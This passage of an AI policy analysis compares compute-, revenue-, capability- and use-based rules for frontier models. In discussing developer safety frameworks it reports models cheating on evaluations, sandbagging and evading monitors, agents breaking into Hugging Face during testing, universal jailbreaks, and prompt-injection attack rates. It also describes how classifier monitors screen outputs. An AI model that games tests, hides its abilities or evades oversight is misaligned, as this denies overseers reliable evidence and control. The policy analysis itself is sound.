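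California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to receive it, while the EU can fine a company 3 per cent of its annual revenue. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit therefore probably matter more than fines under the American laws.

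Smaller developers do not face even these fines. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large frontier developers, as did the one in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version before the final text. A start-up that failed to report an incident would break the law in California or New York but would not risk a civil penalty under it.

### The three illustrative models again

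The small model, at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the middle model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, are both below the state threshold. A company that has trained nothing larger has no duties under these laws, whether it earns $20 million a year or $20 billion. The middle model's developer has systemic-risk duties in the EU, but the model would become a frontier model in these states only if the developer used another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other changes.

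The size of the company matters only for the large model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would have to meet every requirement in the right-hand column of the table. It would become a large frontier developer when it began the training run, because California and New York count the compute that a developer intends to use. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to publish the basic report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers where the law requires it. Even if the two companies' models were equally capable, only the larger company would have to publish anything about whether its model could help make a weapon.

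The mixture-of-experts version of the large model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls outside all three laws unless its developer has also trained a bigger model.

### A large developer's smaller models

If the $2 billion company sells the small model alongside the large one, the large model makes it a large frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to frontier models. The company does not have to write a transparency report for the small model, include it in the safety framework or report incidents that involve only that model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report such incidents.

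California's whistleblower rules are an exception. Their definition of catastrophic risk refers to any *foundation* model from a frontier developer, so they protect an employee who warns of a grave danger from the small model. The Illinois definition refers to frontier models instead. In all three states, a harm that involves several models could also count if the frontier model materially contributed to it, as it clearly would by planning an attack that cheaper models carried out.

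These laws use the company's size to decide how heavy the duties are, but attach most of the duties to individual models. They cover the combinations of models that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan only where the frontier model plays a real part.

None of the three final definitions mentions distillation. Each counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an existing foundation model. If the company trains the small model from scratch on text that the large model generated, the compute used to train the large model does not appear to count. The laws also do not mention the compute used to generate the text. This omission would rarely matter, because the large model would have to generate almost 50 trillion tokens to bring the small model's total to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the small model trains on only 15 trillion.

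The result changes if the company makes its small model by removing parameters from the large one and training what remains. Read literally, the definition treats the small model as a modified version of the large one and counts the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP toward its total. Two small models with the same price and ability could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because the company made them differently.

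A start-up that fine-tunes another company's open frontier model probably has no duties as a frontier developer under California or New York law. Both states define a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used very little.

### The cliff at the threshold and dangerous small firms

Any threshold treats similar companies differently. A frontier developer that earned $499 million last year has a few light duties, while one that earned $501 million needs a framework, regular reports on internal use and, in Illinois, an audit. Latham & Watkins advises growing companies to prepare well before they exceed the threshold, because they could face substantial fines for complying late.

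The laws soften this in two ways. Frontier developers below the revenue line already have the basic duties. The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, which gives developers some warning. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would become large on 1 January 2029, and Illinois allows another 90 days before the audit duty begins. The compute threshold has no similar transition. A wealthy company whose largest model took 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train has no duties under these laws.

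A company might instead split itself up so that no part exceeds the revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to spot among so few firms. The states' rule on affiliates is a similar remedy.

The more serious worry is that a small firm could have a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may prove inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, since their models would pose new risks first. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second set of company rules might work for a while if only a few firms had such models. Strict limits on who may possess or use the models would threaten personal liberty and might fail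 without international agreement. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against attack.

California's legislature made the same concession in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the department can recommend changes but only the legislature can adopt them.

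Sparing small firms therefore relies on the assumption that dangerous abilities will stay expensive. That assumption is easier to defend for university research, which New York exempts outright at accredited colleges in the state, than for a well-funded start-up that has already trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a start-up could surely afford to summarise its risk tests, and requiring it to do so would make the laws only slightly more complex.

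### Federal preemption

Congress could displace all three laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides conflicting state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Federal duties would therefore still depend partly on company size.

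A Senate draft went further. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain in place.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois blamed this inaction for the states' decision to legislate, according to the Daily Herald. Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the resulting laws cause developers. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "de facto national compliance standard", because frontier developers operate in all three states. The second description fits better for now, because the thresholds and most of the duties match, and a company can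 meet the differing deadlines by following the shortest. Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception.

Federal rules could also replace some state requirements without preemption. California and New York can let developers meet a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if those rules include equivalent independent audits. The voluntary review of new models that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would have to expand considerably to qualify.

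## The view that duties should follow measured capability

The American state laws can impose different duties on two companies with equally dangerous models because one earns more. The EU's compute threshold can exempt a strong small model from the heavier duties while imposing them on a weaker large one. Supporters of capability-based duties would settle both cases by testing the models. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, they would require its developer to guard against that, however little the model cost to train. They would let developers sell other models with ordinary protections, whatever their size.

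Developers can also use test results to choose safeguards. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that a model may be dangerous, but it does not show whether the model needs filters for questions about viruses or limits on hacking. Capability thresholds still apply when training methods improve. If researchers learn to fit the same ability into a model a tenth of the size, the smaller model crosses the same threshold, and legislatures do not have to revise it.

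Developers have applied this view most fully in their own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

### From threat model to release

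A framework begins with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to do great damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold for such damage at thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, far above the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the state laws. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can identify a plausible way for such harm to occur and measure how close a model is to enabling it. The harm must also be unachievable with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities.

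OpenAI believes that a novice's main obstacle in biology is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that papers leave out and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, so its biology tests concentrate on those skills. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score based on how human experts perform. OpenAI ran four such tests on the GPT-5.6 family in 2026.

| What the test measures | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
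|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.5% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Obscure practical knowledge about making biological threats | 80% | 84.1% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Testers try to elicit as much capability from the model as a determined attacker could. They use the strongest settings, the best available software tools, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. On the third test in the table, OpenAI counted any remaining refusals as correct answers, so that they would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

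The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The scores alone do not determine its decision. After scores on three of the four tests exceeded their cutoffs, OpenAI treated the models as "High" in biology as a precaution, adding that laboratory studies with real people might later lead it to revise this classification. No model reached the cutoff on any of the three harder tests for the next level, "Critical". In one of these, the model had to predict which variants of a virus used to carry genes would assemble properly. GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions correlated at 0.529 with the laboratory results, below the cutoff of 0.600.

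Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. The advisory group then recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

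### The thresholds at three developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow much the same sequence but define their thresholds differently. The table lists the main thresholds in OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** helps novices create known threats. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. **CB-2:** replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Tracked and critical levels, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
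| Cyberattacks | **High:** removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | No separate threshold | Critical level |
| Automated AI research | **High:** equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. **Critical:** fully automates the research | Replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical levels |
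| Sabotage by the AI itself | Under study, without a threshold | Has enough access and autonomy that serious sabotage is plausible | Tracked level |
| Mass manipulation | Handled outside the framework | No separate threshold | Critical level |

Anthropic says a model would reach CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

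The rows on automated research and sabotage contain Anthropic's two autonomy thresholds. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats the sabotage threshold as applying to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but finds that neither model reaches the automated research threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on a test of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85 per cent.

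Google DeepMind defines a critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. In April 2026 it added tracked levels for significant risks that appear at lower levels of ability. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, because a model might otherwise cross a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, staff judge how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they decide the model is still far from it, they may raise the alert threshold.

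### Which models each framework covers

None of the three developers has promised to run every test on every model. OpenAI applies its framework to each frontier model it plans to release, and to any AI agent that substantially advances what its systems can do. It must run automated tests on every model the framework covers, and it does more expensive work, such as laboratory studies, if its advisory group asks for it.

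OpenAI's framework covers a distilled model or a minor update only if it shows an unexpectedly large increase in ability. Under a footnote, a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will not normally need further safety measures. This makes sense because the copy is seldom better than the original. But the footnote does not cover a small model made from one that has already reached that threshold, as the best models now have.

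Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. Lighter checks of the model's origin, size and general test scores help staff decide whether a full assessment is needed. For models behind the frontier, Google DeepMind says only that it "may" run these checks.

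Anthropic's written policy has the broadest coverage. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models, including cheap ones, and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from autonomy. In each report, it must provide evidence of what every covered model can do and explain why the benefits justify the risks. However, it can analyse similar models as a group, and the policy does not prescribe a fixed set of tests, so Anthropic decides how closely to examine a small model.

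### Cheap models cross the thresholds

Until 2026, a company could reasonably expect its small models to stay below its danger thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High in both biology and cybersecurity. No smaller member of an OpenAI family had received a High rating in any category before. Luna was weaker than Sol at hacking but still crossed the same threshold. None of the three was rated High in AI self-improvement.

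Anthropic's cheapest line of models also moved to stricter protections. The company released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under ASL-2, the lower of the two standards of protection it was then using. A year later, it treated Haiku 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the much larger Opus 5. Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two releases, so the labels do not correspond exactly, but a CB-1 model must have at least the protections of ASL-3, the higher of the two earlier standards. These include filters on questions and answers, searches for jailbreaks and tighter security.

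At the top of the range, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Sol had been unable to complete any such attack two months earlier.

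These ratings separate the models in a way that size alone could not. Luna and Sol are both rated High, although one costs far less to run. Sol and Astra were both flagships when they came out, but only Astra is rated Critical. For the three illustrative models of the earlier sections, the duties would depend on test results rather than on compute or the developer's revenue.

### Matching the safeguards to the model

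Models with the same rating can have different safeguards. OpenAI trained all three GPT-5.6 models to refuse dangerous requests, and a two-stage monitor covers all of them. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology or hacking. A slower reasoning model then checks the answer and blocks it if it is too risky. On difficult examples that OpenAI assembled, the monitor caught 94.8 per cent of the risky material in biology and 80.6 per cent in cybersecurity.

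Only Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity. When these detect that a harmful answer may be coming, OpenAI's system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for every model because each model has its own internal patterns, so they are harder to justify for a cheap model.

OpenAI says Luna has weaker safeguards than Sol because it is less capable. An attacker may still prefer Luna if its weaker safeguards outweigh its lower capability. OpenAI's published detection rates are for the monitoring system as a whole, not for each model. Giving Luna weaker safeguards is defensible as long as it is much less useful for the worst attacks. If a later version of Luna matches Sol's capabilities, it should get Sol's safeguards.

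Stronger safeguards also hinder honest users. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and some of what they block is legitimate. OpenAI therefore lets people in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which gives them an answer of somewhat lower quality.

Anthropic distinguishes between its models in biology. Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are both CB-1, and both have filters against help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 also has broader safeguards that restrict research useful for either medicine or weapons, because Anthropic concluded that it comes much closer to CB-2 than Haiku does. These resemble the safeguards that the policy reserves for CB-2 models, so Anthropic applied them before the threshold required it. Sonnet 5.5 doesn't have them, even though it scores almost as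 high as Opus on Anthropic's general capability index, because the company rates it well below Opus at developing new weapons. A rule based on general ability would probably have treated Opus and Sonnet alike.

Sometimes one model has two sets of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and offers Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, mainly to vetted users. OpenAI has similar programmes for security professionals and biologists. In these cases, measured capability determines the default safeguards, and the developer relaxes them for people it has reason to trust.

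OpenAI had to protect against Astra itself as well as against its users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tighter isolation and monitoring inside the company, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Outside the company, a monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Even when a business uses Astra to write ordinary software, the monitor may interrupt a long task.

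### How far the tests can be trusted

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model may fail a test of an ability it has. Cheating can also make a result unreliable. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the result robust.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities, would be a bigger problem for this view. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not fall. Astra's results are more worrying, because OpenAI's monitors did not catch it when OpenAI pushed it to underperform in tests and avoid detection. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it did so in its safety tests. It evidently did not hide much of its hacking ability, since it was rated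 Critical, but a low score from a similar model would deserve less trust.

Developers deal with this uncertainty by setting alerts below the real threshold and treating borderline models as having crossed it. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that *any* model has reached CB-1, including ones more capable than Haiku 5.5. Haiku's rating is therefore a precaution, based more on Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger than on proof that Haiku could help someone make a weapon. This caution is sensible when the possible harm is so large, but it weakens the claim that capability tests would spare harmless models.

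A test also stops distinguishing between strong models once they all score near the maximum. On two of the four biology tests, the best GPT-5.6 model scored below the older GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suspects that the tests have reached their limit. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Because the public questions might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

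A near-perfect score on a saturated test is still good evidence that a model has reached the lower threshold, but it does little to rule out the higher one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in February, saying that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Small models are less affected for now, since most remain further from the higher thresholds. As they improve, their developers will need the harder tests as well.

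A threshold for dangerous abilities can also miss risks that come from weakness. Models that act as agents read emails and web pages, where attackers may hide instructions, such as one to forward a company's private messages to a stranger. In one set of tests, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 per cent against Opus 5.5. Haiku's biology rating does not measure this risk.

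### Who decides that a model has passed

All three companies assess their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision about risk and release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI has not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which makes its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk hard to enforce.

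A company can also change its rules as its models get close to triggering them. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

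OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also consider what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can count the availability of similar models as a reason to accept a risk. The same test score could therefore lead to different safeguards in different years. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that depends heavily on such comparisons.

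The best answer to self-grading is outside testing, and much of it is already happening. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Sol on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Both results support OpenAI's decision to treat Sol as High.

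Outsiders had less influence over the decision about whether the safeguards were good enough. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported and released the models, although the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks. Outside testers can report weaknesses in a company's safeguards, but under all three frameworks the company decides what level of weakness is acceptable. A law could keep the capability tests and give that decision to someone else.

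### Finding out after the money is spent

Defenders of compute thresholds have a strong point about timing, since a developer cannot test a model before it exists. This matters most at the Critical level. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and a company can comply only if it recognizes in time that a model is Critical. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out that rating for the model.

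Developers can reduce the problem by testing unfinished versions. OpenAI provides for this when its forecasts suggest that a model could pose severe risks during development, and this is roughly how it identified Astra as a risk. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But by the time developers can test a partly trained model, they have already spent much of the money, so it makes sense to also use compute as an early signal of which training runs to watch.

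Timing is less of a problem for the smaller models in a family. They cost less to train, and the developer can use the flagship to predict some of what they will soon be able to do. OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by July its cheapest model had the same rating. A large developer can therefore start planning safeguards for its small models as soon as its flagship crosses a threshold. A start-up that makes only small models has no flagship to learn from, and may have to pay for a full set of tests to find out what its models can do.

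## The view that duties should follow use

On the fourth view, duties should depend on how organizations such as hospitals and employers use a model. Capability tests show only what a model can do when testers push it hard. A cheap model that helps decide which patients a doctor sees first can hurt people simply by making mistakes, even if it has no dangerous abilities, while a far more powerful model may do little harm if it only drafts emails.

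Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare models to vehicles. A Ford F-150 is much bigger and more powerful than a Fiat, but inexperienced teenagers driving Fiats at 90 miles an hour are more dangerous than careful drivers driving F-150s through town at 10. The same speed limits therefore apply to both. The comparison only partly supports their view, because carmakers must also meet safety standards before they sell either vehicle, whoever will drive it.

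Frazier and Reddie's technical argument is stronger. A model learns the patterns in its training data and becomes less reliable when it is used on data that looks different, a problem known as distribution shift. A model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Measuring its training compute or testing its knowledge of weapons would not reveal this. Frazier and Reddie propose that developers disclose which fields their training data covers, where it came from and how old it is. An industry body or a government agency could then rate models for particular uses, much as video games are rated by age.

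In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) argue that India should use the smallest model sufficient for each task, partly because smaller, well-defined systems are often easier to interpret and govern. They accept that an efficient system can still be unjust, and they want human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known statement of this view when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, selected models by size. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

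Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would also have needed an annual independent audit.

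Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

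Only Newsom's complaint about settings is an argument for regulating use. His point about smaller models supports capability tests at least as well, and he asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

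The commentator Zvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill did not restrict functions. A developer would have had to establish that its model was safe to release, and customers could then have used it for anything. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer by the bill's supporters, also says that companies building applications would have had few or no new duties. A business using a covered model to draft emails would have had nothing to file, but the model's developer would have had to meet the full requirements even if every customer used it that way. This may be what Newsom meant.

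Defenders also thought it odd to reject a bill on large models because it left out small ones. Michael Cohen, one of several critics Zvi quotes, said California could have started with the bigger models and expanded the law later. Another, the journalist Kelsey Piper, saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for start-ups. Both doubted Newsom had given his real reasons. Zvi pointed out that the governor had earlier worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on small companies. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI under no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

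Newsom was partly right about small models. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating even their cheapest new models as having crossed danger thresholds. But these were general-purpose models, and the companies classified them based on test results, not on where customers used them.

SB 1047 would have adapted poorly to this change. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, report that critics thought its threshold too rigid. The final text let a state agency change the compute figure from January 2027. But the $100 million cost test would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation, so a cheaper model would have been exempt whatever compute figure the agency chose.

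### High-risk uses in EU law

The EU's AI Act already regulated uses when Newsom vetoed the bill. Its rules on high-risk uses apply to whole AI systems, not to models alone. A system can be high-risk in two ways. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that one covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale.

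The other way for a system to be labelled high-risk is to have a use listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, a copy of that part of the Act. The listed uses include filtering job applications, marking students' work and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The list can be very specific, covering the scoring of people's creditworthiness, for example, but not the detection of financial fraud. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk under conditions in the Act, but its provider must document that assessment and register the system.

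None of these criteria is based on training compute or the number of parameters. Company size affects the duties slightly, since small and medium-sized firms can use a simpler quality management system, but it does not affect which systems are high-risk.

The company that makes a high-risk system, its provider, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, its deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must inform its workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must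 tell people affected by the kinds of decisions listed in Annex III that AI is involved.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark.

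These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

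### The same small model in a hospital and a games company

Suppose that a public hospital and a games company both use the small illustrative model from the earlier sections, each for several jobs.

| Job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital drafts appointment letters | No | Not on the list |
| Hospital ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Emergency patient triage |
| Hospital decides who is eligible for cancer screening | Yes | Eligibility for a public healthcare service |
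| Games company writes dialogue for characters | No | Not on the list |
| Games company filters job applicants | Yes | Recruitment |

The duties depend on what the AI is used for, so a games company can have high-risk duties and a hospital can use AI without them. Replacing the small model with the large one would not change any answer in the table.

Small differences in use can change whether a system counts as high-risk. In one European Commission example, a system that invites people to a mammogram after assessing their eligibility is high-risk. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided that nobody uses its output to set priorities.

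If the hospital buys a finished triage tool, the supplier has the provider's duties and the hospital has the deployer's. If the hospital instead uses a general chatbot to rank patients, although its maker has clearly excluded medical uses, the hospital changes the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Makers of cheap general-purpose products therefore have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses, and customers who ignore the exclusion take on the most demanding work.

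### What a deployer can check

A hospital is badly placed to find out why an AI tool makes mistakes. Its staff might notice that a triage tool keeps ranking chest pain too low, but they cannot tell whether the training data contained too few older women. If the supplier built the tool on another company's model, it may not know either, especially if that model is open-source and exempt from the EU's duty to inform companies that build on it.

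Defenders of use-based rules can reply that most of the duties in Article 26 concern things a deployer can see, such as the system's outputs and any input data it controls. A hospital also knows things the model's developer cannot, including who its patients are and whether a nurse has time to question the ranking.

Even these duties take effort to meet. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide for small businesses, warns that many firms will offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. They will need to name a reviewer, say when that person must step in, and record what happens when the system malfunctions.

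Zvi expects use-based rules to burden small companies more than SB 1047 would have, because every business that uses AI would have to check a growing list of requirements. He cites Dean Ball's warning that companies seeking contracts with California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball later co-wrote the case for regulating developers by size.

The EU's experience gives this criticism some support. According to its 2026 regulation, delays in preparing standards and national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Nobody has had to comply with the high-risk duties yet, so it is still unknown whether they will protect patients and job applicants well enough to justify the cost.

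### Misuse, theft and harm during development

Use-based rules work best on organisations that want to obey the law. Someone using a model to plan a biological attack will ignore requirements to appoint a competent overseer and keep logs for six months. Zvi argues that only developers can prevent such misuse without massive intrusion into everyone else's lives, because people can quickly turn a capable general model to any purpose.

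People who steal a model are equally unlikely to comply with duties attached to its use. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect against theft before training began, and counted the theft or escape of a model's parameters as a safety incident. A law based on a system's intended purpose also does little to regulate a model still in testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during an evaluation, before any customer had chosen a use for them.

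Some defenders answer that safety is not a property of a model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This is true of a model that sorts job applications, but much less convincing for one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computers, since any setting with internet access might be dangerous. Frazier and Reddie partly concede this by accepting that compute may be a rough guide to capability in areas such as synthetic biology, and that a compute threshold could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses.

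Use-based rules can also reach the companies that make AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, but providers of other systems also have to plan for customers who break the rules. Their systems are banned if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output.

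This approach suits a harm that regulators can describe precisely and testers can reproduce. It would be harder to apply to a cyberattack that nobody has thought of. The ban also applies to providers only when they put a system on the market or into service, so it does not address theft or accidents during development.

### Why the two kinds of rule coexist

The EU first planned to regulate AI according to its use. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they posed. It did not address generative AI, as van Kolfschooten (2024) notes in a paper on health AI. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes the final law as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

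California also ended up regulating both models and uses. Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, which again selects models by training compute. He had already approved laws on particular uses.

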